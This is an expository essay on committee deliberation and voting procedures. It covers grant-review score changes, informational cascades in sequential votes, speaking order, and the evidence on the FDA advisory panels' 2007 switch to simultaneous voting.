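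Social comparison theory implies that the two camps in an evenly divided group should move further apart, while persuasive arguments theory implies that they should move closer together, because each camp hears reasons it hadn't thought of. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* describes two experiments on this with 455 undergraduates. The camps moved a long way towards each other, an effect much larger than the usual polarization.

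A chair who knows only that a committee is "mildly in favor" on average can't tell how discussion will change its members' views. If all seven members lean slightly towards yes, discussion will probably make them more confident. If four are firmly in favor and three firmly against, the average may be the same, but the two sides should move closer together.

A committee can be right to grow more confident during a discussion. Suppose seven members start from even odds that a drug is acceptable, and each then finds evidence that raises the probability to 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If their evidence is independent, pooling it multiplies the starting odds by 1.5 seven times, to about 17 to 1, or a probability of 94%. But if all seven got to 60% by reading the same briefing, they have nothing new to tell each other and should stay at 60%.

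A yes or no vote would hide this. The seven members would vote 7 to 0 before and after the discussion, and only their confidence would change. That could still do damage, because an overconfident committee is less likely to ask for another trial or a lower dose.

### How grant reviewers changed their scores

Most of this evidence comes from students. The panels that review medical research proposals for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) provide evidence about experts. They judge the merit of proposals, not the safety of products, but they are useful to study because reviewers record scores before they meet. Usually three assigned reviewers score an application in advance. The whole panel then discusses it, and every member gives a final score.

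*An Analysis of Preliminary and Post-Discussion Priority Scores for Grant Applications* (Martin, Kopstein and Janice, 2010) compared the scores given before and after discussion to 1,395 real applications. The average score changed in 96% of cases, but usually not by much, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.78. The change was large enough to matter in practice for about 13% of applications. Some of the change doesn't reflect anyone changing their mind, because the preliminary average came from three people and the final one from the whole panel, usually 20 to 35 members.

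It would be more useful to know whether the changes were improvements. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, came closer to answering this. They recruited 42 experienced NIH reviewers and had four panels judge the same pool of 25 cancer research applications, scoring each from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). In one discussion, after a colleague listed an application's strengths, a reviewer admitted to having been too harsh and changed a score of 5 to a 3.

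Changes like this increased agreement within each panel. Pier and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Among a panel's assigned reviewers, agreement rose from 0.09 before the discussion to 0.55 afterwards. But agreement between panels fell from 0.23 to 0.10, and it was slightly below zero when the scores of all the other members were included.

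The most extreme case was an application that three of the panels discussed. Their assigned reviewers initially gave it average scores of 2.0, 2.7 and 3.3. After discussion, the panels gave it 2.0, 2.9 and 5.0. If discussion had brought each panel closer to the application's true merit, the panels should also have come closer to each other. Members of any one panel could have been impressed by how well they agreed, without knowing that another panel had agreed on a different score.

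Only twelve applications were discussed by more than one panel, and the increase in the gap between panels narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. But Pier and colleagues cite a Finnish study in which discussion also didn't make reviews more reliable. That study randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels, which judged the same 65 applications.

One possible cause is that each panel worked out its own meaning for the scores. Pier and colleagues counted 71 occasions on which members justified their scores or challenged someone else's. One panel might have called "good" what another called "excellent", even if both saw the same strengths and weaknesses. Approval committees have the same problem with "acceptable" risk, unless the question they vote on defines the term.

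Reviewers can also change their overall verdict without changing their assessment of the details. *NIH peer review*, a study of racial disparities in NIH scores, found that only 43% of the assigned reviewers who changed their overall score after the discussion made matching changes to their scores on specific criteria. The others may have deferred to the group, or they may not have bothered to update the rest of the form.

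### When to ask members what they think

A committee can collect opinions before the meeting, partway through or only at the end. The hidden-profile experiments give little reason to think that waiting until the end is the best way to keep minds open. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, students recorded their first preferences privately, and the initial majority still nearly always won. Members can notice which way a conversation is going without a formal poll, but a chair who hasn't taken one may spend an hour on a point that nobody disputes.

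An early straw poll, a non-binding show of opinion, would reveal where the disagreement lies. If the poll is open, members also learn their colleagues' preferences before hearing what those colleagues know. Social comparison can then shift opinions without any arguments. The order in which people answer is a separate problem.

On NIH panels, the assigned reviewers announce their scores before the discussion starts. According to *Laughter and the Chair* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2019), these scores anchor those of the other panelists. Martin and colleagues found that the final average stayed within the range of the preliminary scores 80% of the time. The preliminary scores contained real information about the application, so this doesn't prove anchoring. The rules also discouraged outliers, since members who wanted to score far outside the announced range had to explain why to the panel.

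The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, lets members learn from each other without a public poll. Members send their estimates to a coordinator, who returns an anonymous summary, usually with the members' reasons. Members can then revise their estimates, and the process repeats for one or more rounds. Nobody has to contradict a senior colleague face to face or explain a change of mind in public.

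Anonymity doesn't stop people from following the group. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments in which a total of 369 experts scored medical research proposals online, then saw scores from anonymous "other reviewers" and could revise their own. This resembles a single Delphi round without the reasons. The researchers had made up the other scores, so seeing them could improve accuracy only by prompting a second look. In a related experiment, 47.1% of reviewers changed their scores, according to Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from ‘peers’*, while nobody in a control group did. Very highly cited reviewers changed theirs 24% less often than others. If that happens in a Delphi round, the group's average will move towards the scores of its most cited members, even though nobody knows who they are.

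Seeing lower scores changed experts' own scores more than seeing higher scores did. Compared with experts who saw scores similar to their own, those who saw lower scores cut theirs by 0.76 points on average, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45. Part of this gap may come from differences in the experts' first scores. Among experts with middling first scores, who could have received either kind of feedback, the figures were 0.63 and 0.56, although some other comparisons within this group gave a wider gap.

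One expert in Lane and colleagues' second experiment gave a proposal a 5, saw fake scores of 1 to 3 attributed to other reviewers, and lowered the score to 3. The expert explained that the applicants hadn't controlled for an important influence on the gut bacteria they wanted to study. Even with this written explanation, it's hard to tell whether the fake scores prompted a closer reading that found a real flaw or the expert looked for a reason to agree with the others.

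If the effect carries over to approval committees, anonymous feedback would probably lead to fewer wrong approvals and more wrong refusals. Some committees might welcome that, but deliberately raising the approval threshold seems a better way to become stricter, because the committee can calculate roughly how many more wrong refusals to expect.

### Does writing it down make people stubborn?

A committee can have every member write down a judgement, with reasons, before the meeting. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, students who first wrote down their answers were much less likely to follow a wrong majority. On a real committee, though, the majority is often right, and a member who has committed to an answer might resist good arguments as well as bad ones.

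*Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people cling to their first written score. In the experiment, 108 researchers reviewed a fake computer science paper. One group first saw a frozen version of an animated graph, which made the paper's method look nearly useless. After these reviewers submitted their scores, the experimenters blamed a technical error, showed them the working graph and let them revise. Their revised scores were no lower than those of reviewers who had seen the working graph from the start.

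This is encouraging, but the test was fairly gentle. The frozen graph had lowered the overall scores only modestly, so any stubbornness would have been hard to detect. The reviewers could also blame the software for their first score, whereas a toxicologist who has told ten colleagues that a drug is safe would have to admit an error in front of them. Liu and colleagues mention that at a real computer science conference in 2018, only 13% of review scores changed after the authors replied to criticism. This may be because the reviewers were stubborn or because the replies were weak.

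The evidence suggests that committees should collect written judgements but keep them private at first. A member who hasn't announced a position has less to lose by abandoning it. Members could also give a probability instead of a yes or no, since going from 60% to 45% feels less like backing down than going from yes to no.

Asking for reasons and facts may be even more useful than asking for a verdict. PsyBlog's *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, which summarizes a 2004 research review, reports that people who try to recall relevant information before a meeting are more likely to mention facts that only they know. In the example with eleven facts, the form could ask each member for the strongest points on both sides and anything that colleagues from other fields might have missed. A secretary could then circulate the combined list without names or votes. If everyone filled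 in the form completely, the committee would see all seven unfavorable facts before anybody argued for approval.

The committee could discuss that list first and then hold an anonymous straw poll, leaving enough time to discuss any remaining disagreements. No experiment described here tested this whole sequence. It would also add work for members who already have a lot to read, and some would probably fill in the form in a hurry.

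Even hurried notes would give the committee a record that most approval committees lack. If five of seven members privately leaned towards refusal and the committee then approved the product 7 to 0, whoever receives the advice could ask what changed their minds. A safety result that only one member had known about would be a good reason. If nobody can name a new fact or argument, the unanimous vote deserves much less trust.

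## What happens when members vote one after another

After the discussion, the committee votes either sequentially or simultaneously. In a sequential vote, members vote one after another and hear the earlier votes. In a simultaneous vote, everyone votes before hearing anyone else's vote, though the committee may announce afterwards who voted which way. Sequential voting lets each member explain their vote, but it can leave most of what the members know out of the decision, even if none of them is timid or careless.

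An informational cascade starts when the earlier choices are such strong evidence that the next person does best to copy them, whatever their own information suggests. The economist Abhijit Banerjee showed this in 1992, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed it independently in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*.

### How two votes can decide for nine

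Suppose nine members vote in turn on a drug that is as likely to be acceptable as dangerous. Each has a private assessment that is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, and everybody knows this. They don't discuss the drug. Each wants their own vote to be right, and follows their own assessment if the evidence is evenly balanced.

The first member has no earlier votes to consider and votes according to their own assessment. Suppose they vote yes. If the second member's assessment is also favorable, they vote yes too. If it's unfavorable, the two assessments cancel out, so the second member follows their own and votes no. Either way, the others can tell the second member's private assessment from the vote.

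If the first two members both voted yes, the odds that the drug is acceptable are (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1. Even if the third member's own assessment is unfavorable, the odds fall only to 2.3 to 1, which still favors the drug. The third member therefore votes yes either way.

Suppose the first two members vote yes and the third follows them regardless of their own judgment. The fourth member knows this and learns nothing from the third vote. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after that. The ninth member hears eight yes votes, but only the first two contain any information.

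If the first two disagree, their votes cancel out and the third member starts afresh, with the fourth in the role of the second. Each such pair agrees on the right answer 49% of the time, agrees on the wrong one 9% of the time and splits 42% of the time. The committee is wrong if the first pair to agree is wrong, or if all four pairs split and the ninth member errs:

0.09 × (1 + 0.42 + 0.42² + 0.42³) + 0.42⁴ × 0.3 = 16.0%

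If all nine vote at once, the majority is wrong only 9.9% of the time. The sequential vote is also unanimous 58% of the time, compared with 4% for the simultaneous one. The loss grows with the size of the committee:

| Members | Majority wrong, voting at once | Majority wrong, voting in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 16.3% | 18.1% |
| 9 | 9.9% | 16.0% |
| 19 | 3.3% | 15.5% |

A committee of three loses nothing by voting one after another, because the third vote matters only if the first two members disagree, and then the third member votes independently. But adding ten experts to a committee of nine has almost no benefit if members vote in turn.

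The tally can also badly mislead whoever receives the committee's advice. If nine members all vote yes at once, the odds that the drug is acceptable are about 2,050 to 1. If they vote in turn, the same 9 to 0 result gives odds of only 5.4 to 1. Even a 6 to 3 vote taken at once is better evidence than a unanimous vote taken in turn, with odds of 12.7 to 1.

The result depends somewhat on what members do when the evidence is balanced. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' version, members flip a coin. This makes the second vote less informative, and the nine-member committee is wrong 24.7% of the time, not much better than a single member.

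### Cascades break easily

A cascade rests on so little information that a little more can end it. Suppose eight members have voted yes, and an FDA reviewer then announces one unfavorable finding that is as reliable as a single member's assessment. The finding cancels one of the two assessments behind the eight votes. If the ninth member's assessment is also unfavorable, the evidence is balanced and they vote no.

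Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast cascades with conformity that comes from sanctions or a wish to fit in, which gets harder to break as more people join. In a cascade, the eighth yes vote adds no evidence, but it could make a dissenter feel much more alone. If a late finding easily changes members' votes, they were probably following the evidence. If they privately accept the finding but still vote with the others, embarrassment is the more likely reason.

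To weigh the new finding correctly, the ninth member has to realize that the eight votes contain only two assessments. A member who mistook them for eight independent opinions would put the odds at about 880 to 1 and dismiss the finding. People probably make this mistake quite often, since working out which votes were informative takes some effort.

The assumption that nobody talks is even less realistic. If the nine members honestly told each other their assessments before voting, they would all know the full count, and the voting order would make no difference. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study of FDA panels, criticizes the herding argument (that members vote against their own assessments because earlier votes point the other way) for ignoring discussion. The criticism is fair, but the hidden-profile experiments suggest that discussion often leaves out what only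 one member knows. The result for a real committee therefore lies somewhere between the two columns of the table.

### Why the order might not matter

The cascade argument also assumes that members want their own votes to be right. A diner's meal depends only on their own choice of restaurant, but a committee member has to live with whatever the committee decides. *Sequential Voting Procedures in Symmetric Binary Elections* (Dekel and Piccione, 2000) showed that this difference fundamentally changes the argument.

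The third member in the earlier example has an unfavorable assessment and has just heard two yes votes. If this member cares only about the committee's decision, their vote matters only if the other eight split 4 to 4, which requires four of the six remaining members to vote no. If everyone else votes according to their own assessment, a 4 to 4 split means that the other eight assessments cancel out. The third member's own assessment should then decide the matter, so the right vote is no.

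The same reasoning applies wherever a member votes in the order. The last member may hear a 4 to 4 split while the third can only imagine one, but both should vote as if the other members had split 4 to 4. Therefore, if members would vote by their own assessments in a simultaneous vote, they can do the same when they vote one after another, in any order, and no member gains by voting differently. Hearing the earlier votes reveals who voted yes, but this doesn't help if all members are equally accurate.

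The same holds when approval has to be unanimous, even if some members are more accurate than others. In the earlier example of seven strategic members, the doubtful members already voted as if they had heard six yes votes. Hearing those votes would tell them nothing new, so voting in turn would not change the rates of wrong approvals and refusals.

This is a good argument against the claim that sequential voting must cause herding, but it doesn't rule herding out. Dekel and Piccione mention work by Fey and by Wit, who found a second stable outcome in the same kind of committee, in which members vote by their own assessments until one side leads by two votes and then everyone votes for the leading side. If the third member expects the other six to vote yes whatever happens, a no can't change the decision, so that member is no worse off voting yes. Ali and Kartik (2011), in *Herding with Collective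 Preferences*, also found that herding can occur among people who consider how their choices affect later choices.

In theory, therefore, public-spirited committee members may either vote independently or herd, depending on what they expect of each other. A chair could perhaps influence those expectations by telling members that the committee wants their own assessments even when the result looks settled. That instruction is easy to give, but no experiment described here tested it.

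The equivalence also fails if members differ in accuracy and a majority decides, because it then matters which members voted yes. It fails with more than two options as well. On a panel that can approve a drug, approve it with restrictions or refuse it, later members may learn from the early votes that one option has no chance, and they will then want to choose between the other two.

Hearing an earlier vote is sometimes an advantage. In one of Dekel and Piccione's examples, three members decide by majority, and any of them might discover a fatal flaw. If they vote simultaneously, the other two can outvote the member who found it. If that member votes first, the others infer the flaw from the no vote and rightly vote no too, against their own impressions. A committee that talks could get the same benefit by having the member mention the flaw before the vote.

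### Wanting to be on the winning side

Members may also want to vote with the winning side. A panel member might not want to go on record as the person who opposed a successful drug, or might dislike losing. *Bandwagons and Momentum in Sequential Voting* (Callander, 2007) models voters who want both to vote for the winner and to elect the better candidate.

In the nine-member committee, even a weak wish to avoid the losing side can change votes. Suppose the third member is doubtful but has heard two yes votes, and all the later members will vote by their own assessments. The third member then has a 13.9% chance of casting the deciding vote, and voting no instead of yes makes the right decision only 5.6 percentage points more likely. But a no vote puts this member on the losing side 73% of the time, compared with 13% for a yes vote. If being on the losing side is even a tenth as bad for this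 member as a wrong decision, yes is the better vote.

Once the third member votes yes for this reason, the fourth has the same incentive and can learn less from the third vote. Callander's model has a stable outcome in which a bandwagon is certain to start at some point, though not necessarily after the first two votes. The model was meant for elections such as US presidential primaries, which have many more voters, so a committee of nine could finish voting before a bandwagon starts.

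Callander concluded that simultaneous voting is better in tight elections and sequential voting is better in lopsided ones, where following earlier votes usually helps. Approval committees seem closer to tight elections, at least at the FDA, which convenes panels for delicate cases. According to *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, the agency cited Banerjee and Callander when it explained its switch to simultaneous voting.

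### Cascades in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt published the best-known experiment on cascades in 1997. Each participant received a private signal about which of two equally likely states was true, heard all the earlier guesses, and then announced a guess. The experimenters paid people for guessing correctly. Cascades formed, with people copying earlier guesses that contradicted their own signals.

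It's less clear that the cascades formed for the reasons in the theory. In *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, Huck and Oechssler (1999) tested whether people weigh the evidence as the third member does in the example above, and found little sign that they do. The rule "follow your own signal" explained people's choices much better. If committee members are similarly attached to their own assessments, they will start fewer cascades than the calculation predicts, and voting in turn will do less harm. Newham and Midjord estimate that only about 9% of sequential votes on FDA panels were herd votes.

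The most useful experiment for committees is in *Information Cascades* (2001), where Hung and Plott varied what they paid people for. They used the same kind of private signals and public guesses as Anderson and Holt, in a random order. When they paid each person for a correct guess, cascades appeared, as in Anderson and Holt's experiment. When they paid everyone according to whether the majority was right, cascades became much rarer. When they paid people more for agreeing with the majority than for being right, cascades were again substantial.

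These results fit the theories well. People who care about the group's decision tend to reveal what they know, as they can in Dekel and Piccione's model, and people who gain from agreeing with the majority tend to hide it. A research ethics board that invites back only its agreeable members in effect rewards agreement, as the third payment scheme did.

Deutsch and Gerard's experiment with the Broadway tickets seems to contradict this, since the group prize increased conformity. But that prize depended on individual errors, so a student who believed the others were right would expect to hurt the group's score by disagreeing. Under Hung and Plott's majority rule, one wrong guess doesn't affect the reward if most of the group is right, and an honest guess can help those who come later. This suggests that a committee should take collective responsibility for its decision without tracking who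 voted "correctly", although the two experiments differ in too many ways for the comparison to be strong evidence.

### Should the junior members go first?

One way to order a sequential vote is to start with the junior members. The Mishnah, an early compilation of Jewish law, requires this in capital cases, where the lesser judges, who sat on the side benches, give their opinions first. *Information aggregation in debate* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2001) quotes the rule from the tractate on courts. The commentary derives it from a biblical verse that it reads as a ban on contradicting the chief judge. If the chief judge spoke first, a junior judge who thought the defendant innocent would have to stay silent or violate the ban.

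US Supreme Court justices used to discuss a case in descending order of seniority and then vote in ascending order, largely, it was said, to protect the newer justices from pressure. By the early 1990s they had mostly stopped taking a separate vote, since each justice's comments already indicated how he or she would vote. The old practice gave newer justices limited protection, because they had heard their seniors' views before they voted. A committee that wants the benefit of junior-first voting also has to consider who speaks first.

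There is also a good statistical reason for the rule, because a committee can make far fewer errors when its first voter is slightly less accurate than the others. Suppose that eight of the nine members in the cascade example are right 70% of the time and the first voter is right 71% of the time. If the first two members disagree, the first is slightly more likely to be right, so the second follows the first. Everyone else does the same, and the committee is wrong 29% of the time. If the first voter is right only 69% of the time, the second member votes independently and the committee's error rate falls to 19.7%.

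No real committee knows its members' accuracy this precisely, but the example shows why Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that it may be best for the least accurate people to go first. An expert who votes later can also break a cascade, because the expert has stronger evidence to weigh against the earlier votes.

Ottaviani and Sørensen found that this order isn't always best. In their model, members want to look well informed. A member whose assessment contradicts strong earlier evidence assumes the assessment is probably mistaken and doesn't share it. An official then weighs what everyone said and decides, much as the FDA does after a panel.

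In their example, restated here as a drug approval, expert A is right 62.5% of the time, B 64.3%, C 73.5% and D 83.3%. If A, B and C privately favor approval and D opposes it, the four assessments together favor approval by odds of about 1.7 to 1.

If they speak from least to most accurate, A and B say yes, which makes the odds 3 to 1. C's assessment isn't strong enough to overturn that, so C would say yes regardless and the official learns nothing from the vote. D's assessment is strong enough, and D says no. That lowers the odds to 0.6 to 1, so the official refuses a drug that the full evidence supports. If D speaks before C, the odds are 0.6 to 1 when C votes. C's vote then depends on C's own assessment, so the official can learn from C's yes and approves the drug.

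Ottaviani and Sørensen propose a modified rule based on this example. Members speak in order from least to most accurate, except that anyone who might be swayed by earlier speakers waits until the end. This works if only one person has to wait. With five or more members of nearly equal accuracy, there may be no order that brings out everything they know, because after two people agree, no other member's assessment is strong enough to justify contradicting them. Approval committees often consist of experts with similar qualifications, so changing the order probably can't solve the problem.

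The best order also depends on what members want. If they care only about the decision, Dekel and Piccione show that in a simple setting it's best for the better informed to vote earlier, the opposite of the Mishnah's rule, though they add that exceptions are easy to find. On a real committee, it's hard to know how much each member cares about the decision and how much about looking competent. Ottaviani and Sørensen think juniors are more likely to worry about their reputations than members near the end of their careers, which is another reason to protect juniors by letting them vote first.

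Seniority is also a poor guide to accuracy on a given question. The youngest member of a drug panel may be the only one who has studied the type of liver damage at issue. Under the junior-first rule, the committee would then start with its best-informed member, which is a mistake according to the statistical argument. Drawing lots would at least prevent the same person from voting first and influencing the others at every meeting.

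In Ottaviani and Sørensen's basic model, a simultaneous vote avoids these problems and reveals every member's assessment when the question starts out evenly balanced. But it can fail if the members start out leaning one way. Suppose two experts both begin 65% sure that a drug is acceptable, and one expert's assessments are right 60% of the time and the other's 70%. If they vote at the same time, the weaker expert will vote yes even after an unfavorable assessment, because that assessment isn't reliable enough to outweigh the initial 65%. If the stronger expert goes first and votes no, the question becomes nearly even, and the weaker expert's assessment can decide it. Ottaviani and Sørensen therefore suggest that when opinion starts out lopsided, a few members could speak openly first, and the rest could vote simultaneously once the question is close.

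## What changed when FDA panels began to vote at once

FDA panels switched from sequential to simultaneous voting in the summer of 2007. The agency publishes full transcripts of meetings from before and after the switch, and researchers have used them to estimate how much panel members herded and whether the new procedure improved the panels' advice. The evidence that panels became less unanimous is much stronger than the evidence that they became more accurate.

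### From a roll call to buttons

The switch to simultaneous voting grew out of the controversy over Vioxx, in which critics accused the FDA of being too friendly to the drug industry. Urfalino and Costa report that after an FDA panel voted narrowly for Vioxx and Bextra in February 2005, The New York Times looked into the 32 members' finances and found that ten had ties to drug companies, mostly to Pfizer, which made Bextra.

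Panels were often unanimous, and critics suspected that members who went along with the group were helping the drug companies. A close vote, such as the 17 to 15 vote on Vioxx, gives little reason to worry about conformity. Pink Sheet's *FDA advisory committee changes* (2007) adds that the Institute of Medicine had recommended reforms and that Congress was pressuring the agency.

Under the old procedure, the chair picked someone to start, and voting then followed the seating plan. Each member gave their name, their vote and often a comment. Members knew what their place in the order meant. When a panel first considered Vioxx in 1999, the first voter said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." In 2001, the last voter on Kineret, an arthritis drug, was glad that the count stood at 5 to 2 and that "my vote won't swing the balance".

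Some chairs treated the roll call as part of the discussion. One let an undecided member pass and listen to the others first. Another told a panel in 2006 that members could change their votes after hearing everyone's reasons, and that doing so was "not necessarily a sign of weakness". This is a reasonable way to run a discussion, but nobody can tell from the final count how many members reached the conclusion on their own.

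Under the new procedure, the panel discusses and clarifies the question, and then everyone votes without further comment. After the vote closes, the chair or an official announces the result. Each member's name and vote go on the public record, and members can explain their votes. At first, many panels voted by raising hands, with the yes votes first, so an undecided member could still look around the room. Electronic buttons later prevented this. RPM Report's *Stand Up and Be Counted* remarked that not everyone seemed to know about the change.

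FDA explained its reasons for simultaneous voting in *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008). It worried that early votes could create momentum, especially in front of a "passionate public", and that a remark during the vote could sway members who hadn't voted yet or change how they understood the question. It kept the votes public to know which expert held which opinion.

The reform stopped members from hearing earlier votes and from attaching comments to their own. Urfalino and Costa (2015) argue in *Secret-Public Voting in FDA Advisory Committees* that people have underestimated how much the end of spoken voting mattered. In older transcripts, they found 15 cases of members switching their votes. Ten came from the repeated vote on Bextra, and the other five followed a colleague's comment or a renewed discussion. In 2005, for example, the only member to vote against a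 new warning label for formoterol, a lung drug, switched after hearing colleagues voice the same caveat, which changed the count from 11–1 to 12–0.

These switches are weak evidence of how common herding was, because they wouldn't include a member who planned to vote no but voted yes after hearing six yes votes.

### How many members followed the earlier votes?

Transcripts don't show how members would have voted if they had gone first, so estimating herding requires a model. Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, fitted one to 10,466 votes on 813 questions from 1996 to 2014. Panels were unanimous on 48% of the 375 questions they voted on sequentially and 29% of the 438 they voted on simultaneously.

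In one model of panel voting, every member has a private assessment of the drug. Some members vote only on that assessment, while others also consider the votes they have heard. Simultaneous votes show how often members agree when they can't follow each other. With that as a baseline, the exact order of yes and no votes in the older meetings, when members voted in turn, helps show how many were following others.

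Newham and Midjord estimate that about half of the members were willing to follow earlier votes, but that only 9% of sequential votes were herd votes, cast against the member's own assessment. The second figure is lower because earlier votes often agree with what a member already thinks, and because the member's own evidence is sometimes strong enough to outweigh them. Dividing the second figure by the first suggests that members who were willing to follow cast a herd vote slightly less than one time in five.

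On a panel of eleven, 9% is about one vote per question. One vote rarely changes which side wins, but it can turn a 10 to 1 result into a unanimous one. In a simulation that starts with an evenly balanced question, sequential voting raised the share of unanimous results from 9% to 25%, while the average majority grew only from 80% to 88%. An official who treats unanimity as a special sign of confidence would be misled far more often than one who looks only at which side won.

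Temporary members were more likely than regular members to consider earlier votes (55% versus 38% in the model). This is a little worrying, because the FDA often invites temporary members for their special knowledge of the disease or drug. But Newham and Midjord estimate that regular members were more accurate on average, so temporary members could have had good reason to listen to them. First-time members were also more likely to vote with the majority of votes already cast.

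The 9% estimate depends on the assumption that members' private assessments were equally good before and after 2007. If the reform also changed the discussion, some of the extra agreement before 2007 may have come from members hearing a narrower range of facts, and the model could misclassify that agreement as herding. The direction of the result is still plausible because, even without the model, members' votes matched the preceding vote about 6 percentage points more often under sequential voting, after adjusting for differences in questions and members.

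### Why were later speakers more often in the minority?

If members follow earlier votes, most of the minority should be early voters. In the cascade example with nine members, the last member is never in the minority, because that member either follows the side that is ahead or breaks a 4 to 4 tie.

Broniatowski and Magee found the opposite pattern on the FDA panel that reviews heart and circulation devices. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?* (2013) covers the panel's non-unanimous votes on device approvals from 1997 to 2005. Members whose seats gave them a later turn to speak were more likely to end up in the minority. This was true of both sequential votes and the simultaneous votes that the panel sometimes used even before the reform.

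Simple herding can't explain the pattern in simultaneous votes, since there are no earlier votes to follow. Perhaps the first speakers decide what the discussion is about. If they convince most of the panel that the main danger of a heart valve is blood clots, a later speaker who worries about the valve cracking may struggle to get anyone interested. That speaker then votes no while the rest vote yes. Or whoever drew up the seating plan may have tended to put a certain type of member at the end.

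The evidence isn't very strong. For simultaneous votes, a pattern this pronounced would appear by chance 4.5% of the time, just under the usual 5% cutoff. The analysis also leaves out unanimous votes, where herding would have been most complete. On drug panels, Newham and Midjord found almost no connection between a member's seat and whether they voted with the majority so far. But if the device panel's pattern is real, a committee that votes simultaneously should still vary who speaks first.

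### Did simultaneous voting improve the discussion?

In *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou explain the fall in unanimity differently, arguing that simultaneous voting gives members a reason to ask more questions. Under the old procedure, a member who was confused about the heart data could keep quiet and wait to hear how the cardiologist voted, but now that member has to ask the cardiologist before the vote. In Goizueta Business School's *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions*, Chan says that people who expect a roll call are "less motivated to exchange and defend" their views beforehand.

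Chan and Markou collected the transcripts of 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016, in which panels voted on 1,091 questions about drugs and medical devices. The share of unanimous votes fell from 45% before panels began voting at once to 26% afterwards. Adjusting for differences in the products, questions and panel members made the drop smaller, from 45% to 32%.

Researchers measured how broad each discussion was with software that represents words as points in a 100-dimensional space, with words of similar meaning close together. A discussion of liver enzymes alone would produce a tighter cluster of points than one that also covered pregnancy, trial design and missed doses. The clusters widened after the reform, with the variance in each dimension rising by about 3% on average.

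Meetings with wider clusters were less likely to end in unanimous votes. From this, Chan and Markou calculate that broader discussion accounts for 52.5% of the fall in unanimity. Members' speaking time also became more equal, and the share of questions that named another voting member rose from 8.0% to 9.9%.

This fits the theory well, but there are other explanations. In the same guidance that recommended simultaneous voting, the FDA told chairs to encourage a "robust discussion" beforehand and to ask all members for their views. Chairs who followed this advice would have broadened the discussion and made speaking time more equal under either voting procedure. Chan and Markou also say they used full transcripts, which include the explanations members give after the vote. If those explanations became longer or more regular, part of the change could have happened after everyone had voted.

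A difficult drug can also cause both a broad discussion and a split vote. Suppose one drug has an obvious benefit and few side effects, while another helps some patients and harms others. The panel will probably discuss more topics and disagree more when it considers the second drug. The disagreement would then have little to do with better discussion. Chan and Markou adjusted for several features of each product, such as whether it had a special FDA designation, but these are only rough measures of difficulty.

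Their results also allow for a large drop in herding. After they accounted for the breadth of discussion, the remaining effect of the reform on unanimity was nearly as large as the part they attribute to discussion. The estimate of this remaining effect was so imprecise that it was statistically indistinguishable from zero but could also have been larger than the whole original effect. Members probably both followed each other less and learned more from each other, but the data provide little evidence of how much each change contributed.

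Abstentions could explain some of the fall in unanimity, because they became much more common after 2007 and Chan and Markou don't count a vote as unanimous if anyone abstains. If abstentions happened at random, at the rates that Urfalino and Costa counted, the share of nine-member votes with at least one would rise from 5% to 31%. They probably cluster on a few difficult questions, so the effect would be smaller. Newham and Midjord found a similar fall in unanimity in a dataset of yes and no votes, so abstentions are unlikely to be the main explanation.

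### Did the panels give better advice?

More disagreement doesn't necessarily make a panel better, so Chan and Markou looked at what happened to 215 new drugs that the FDA approved after a panel recommended them. They counted the drugs that left the market because of safety or efficacy problems and those that later received a boxed warning, the most serious warning the FDA puts on a drug's label.

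| | Before the reform | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Left the market | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Got a boxed warning later, among drugs approved without one | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| Got a stronger boxed warning later, among drugs approved with one | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

All three rates fell. Panels recommended 72% of new drugs after the reform, compared with 67% before, so the drop did not come from rejecting a larger share of drugs. Chan told Goizueta Business School that the results were "stunning" and that decisions made by simultaneous voting were "more than twice as effective".

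That claim is too strong, because there were only 11 withdrawals. If the reform had made no difference and the withdrawals had fallen at random among the 215 drugs, six or more would have been in the earlier group about 10% of the time. With two fewer withdrawals, that group's rate would have been 5.7%.

The newer drugs have also been on the market for less time. If half a percent of drugs left the market every year, whatever the voting procedure, a group of drugs would lose 9.5% of its members in 20 years but only 4.9% in 10 years. The difference would look like an improvement in the panels' judgment.

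To address this, Chan and Markou ran another analysis that accounted for how long each drug had been on sale. Only the fall in new boxed warnings was statistically significant. The estimate for withdrawals still showed a fall, but it was no longer significant. The estimated rate of stronger boxed warnings was nearly five times as high after the reform, contrary to expectation, but this estimate was far too imprecise to mean much.

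The raw share of drugs with a later boxed warning fell by 73%, but the adjusted rate fell by 94%. The adjusted figure is a bit suspicious because it comes from only 20 warnings and a model with more than a dozen control variables. Small changes to the model could change it a lot.

The FDA may also have changed when it issues boxed warnings. Before the reform, 27 of the 70 approved drugs (39%) had one from the start, compared with 77 of 145 (53%) afterwards. Chan and Markou would attribute the increase to panels becoming better at spotting severe risks in time. But after the Vioxx scandal, the agency's staff had good reason to put warnings on labels earlier, even if the panels' advice hadn't improved.

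All panels were supposed to switch at the same time, so there is no control group that kept the roll call. Anything else that changed around 2007 could have caused the improvement. The FDA was also tightening its conflict-of-interest rules, lowering the amount that members could earn from affected companies and granting fewer exceptions. McGuireWoods' *New FDA Advisory Committee Guidelines* (2008) reports that the FDA issued its final guidance on conflicts on the same day in August 2008 as its guidance on voting.

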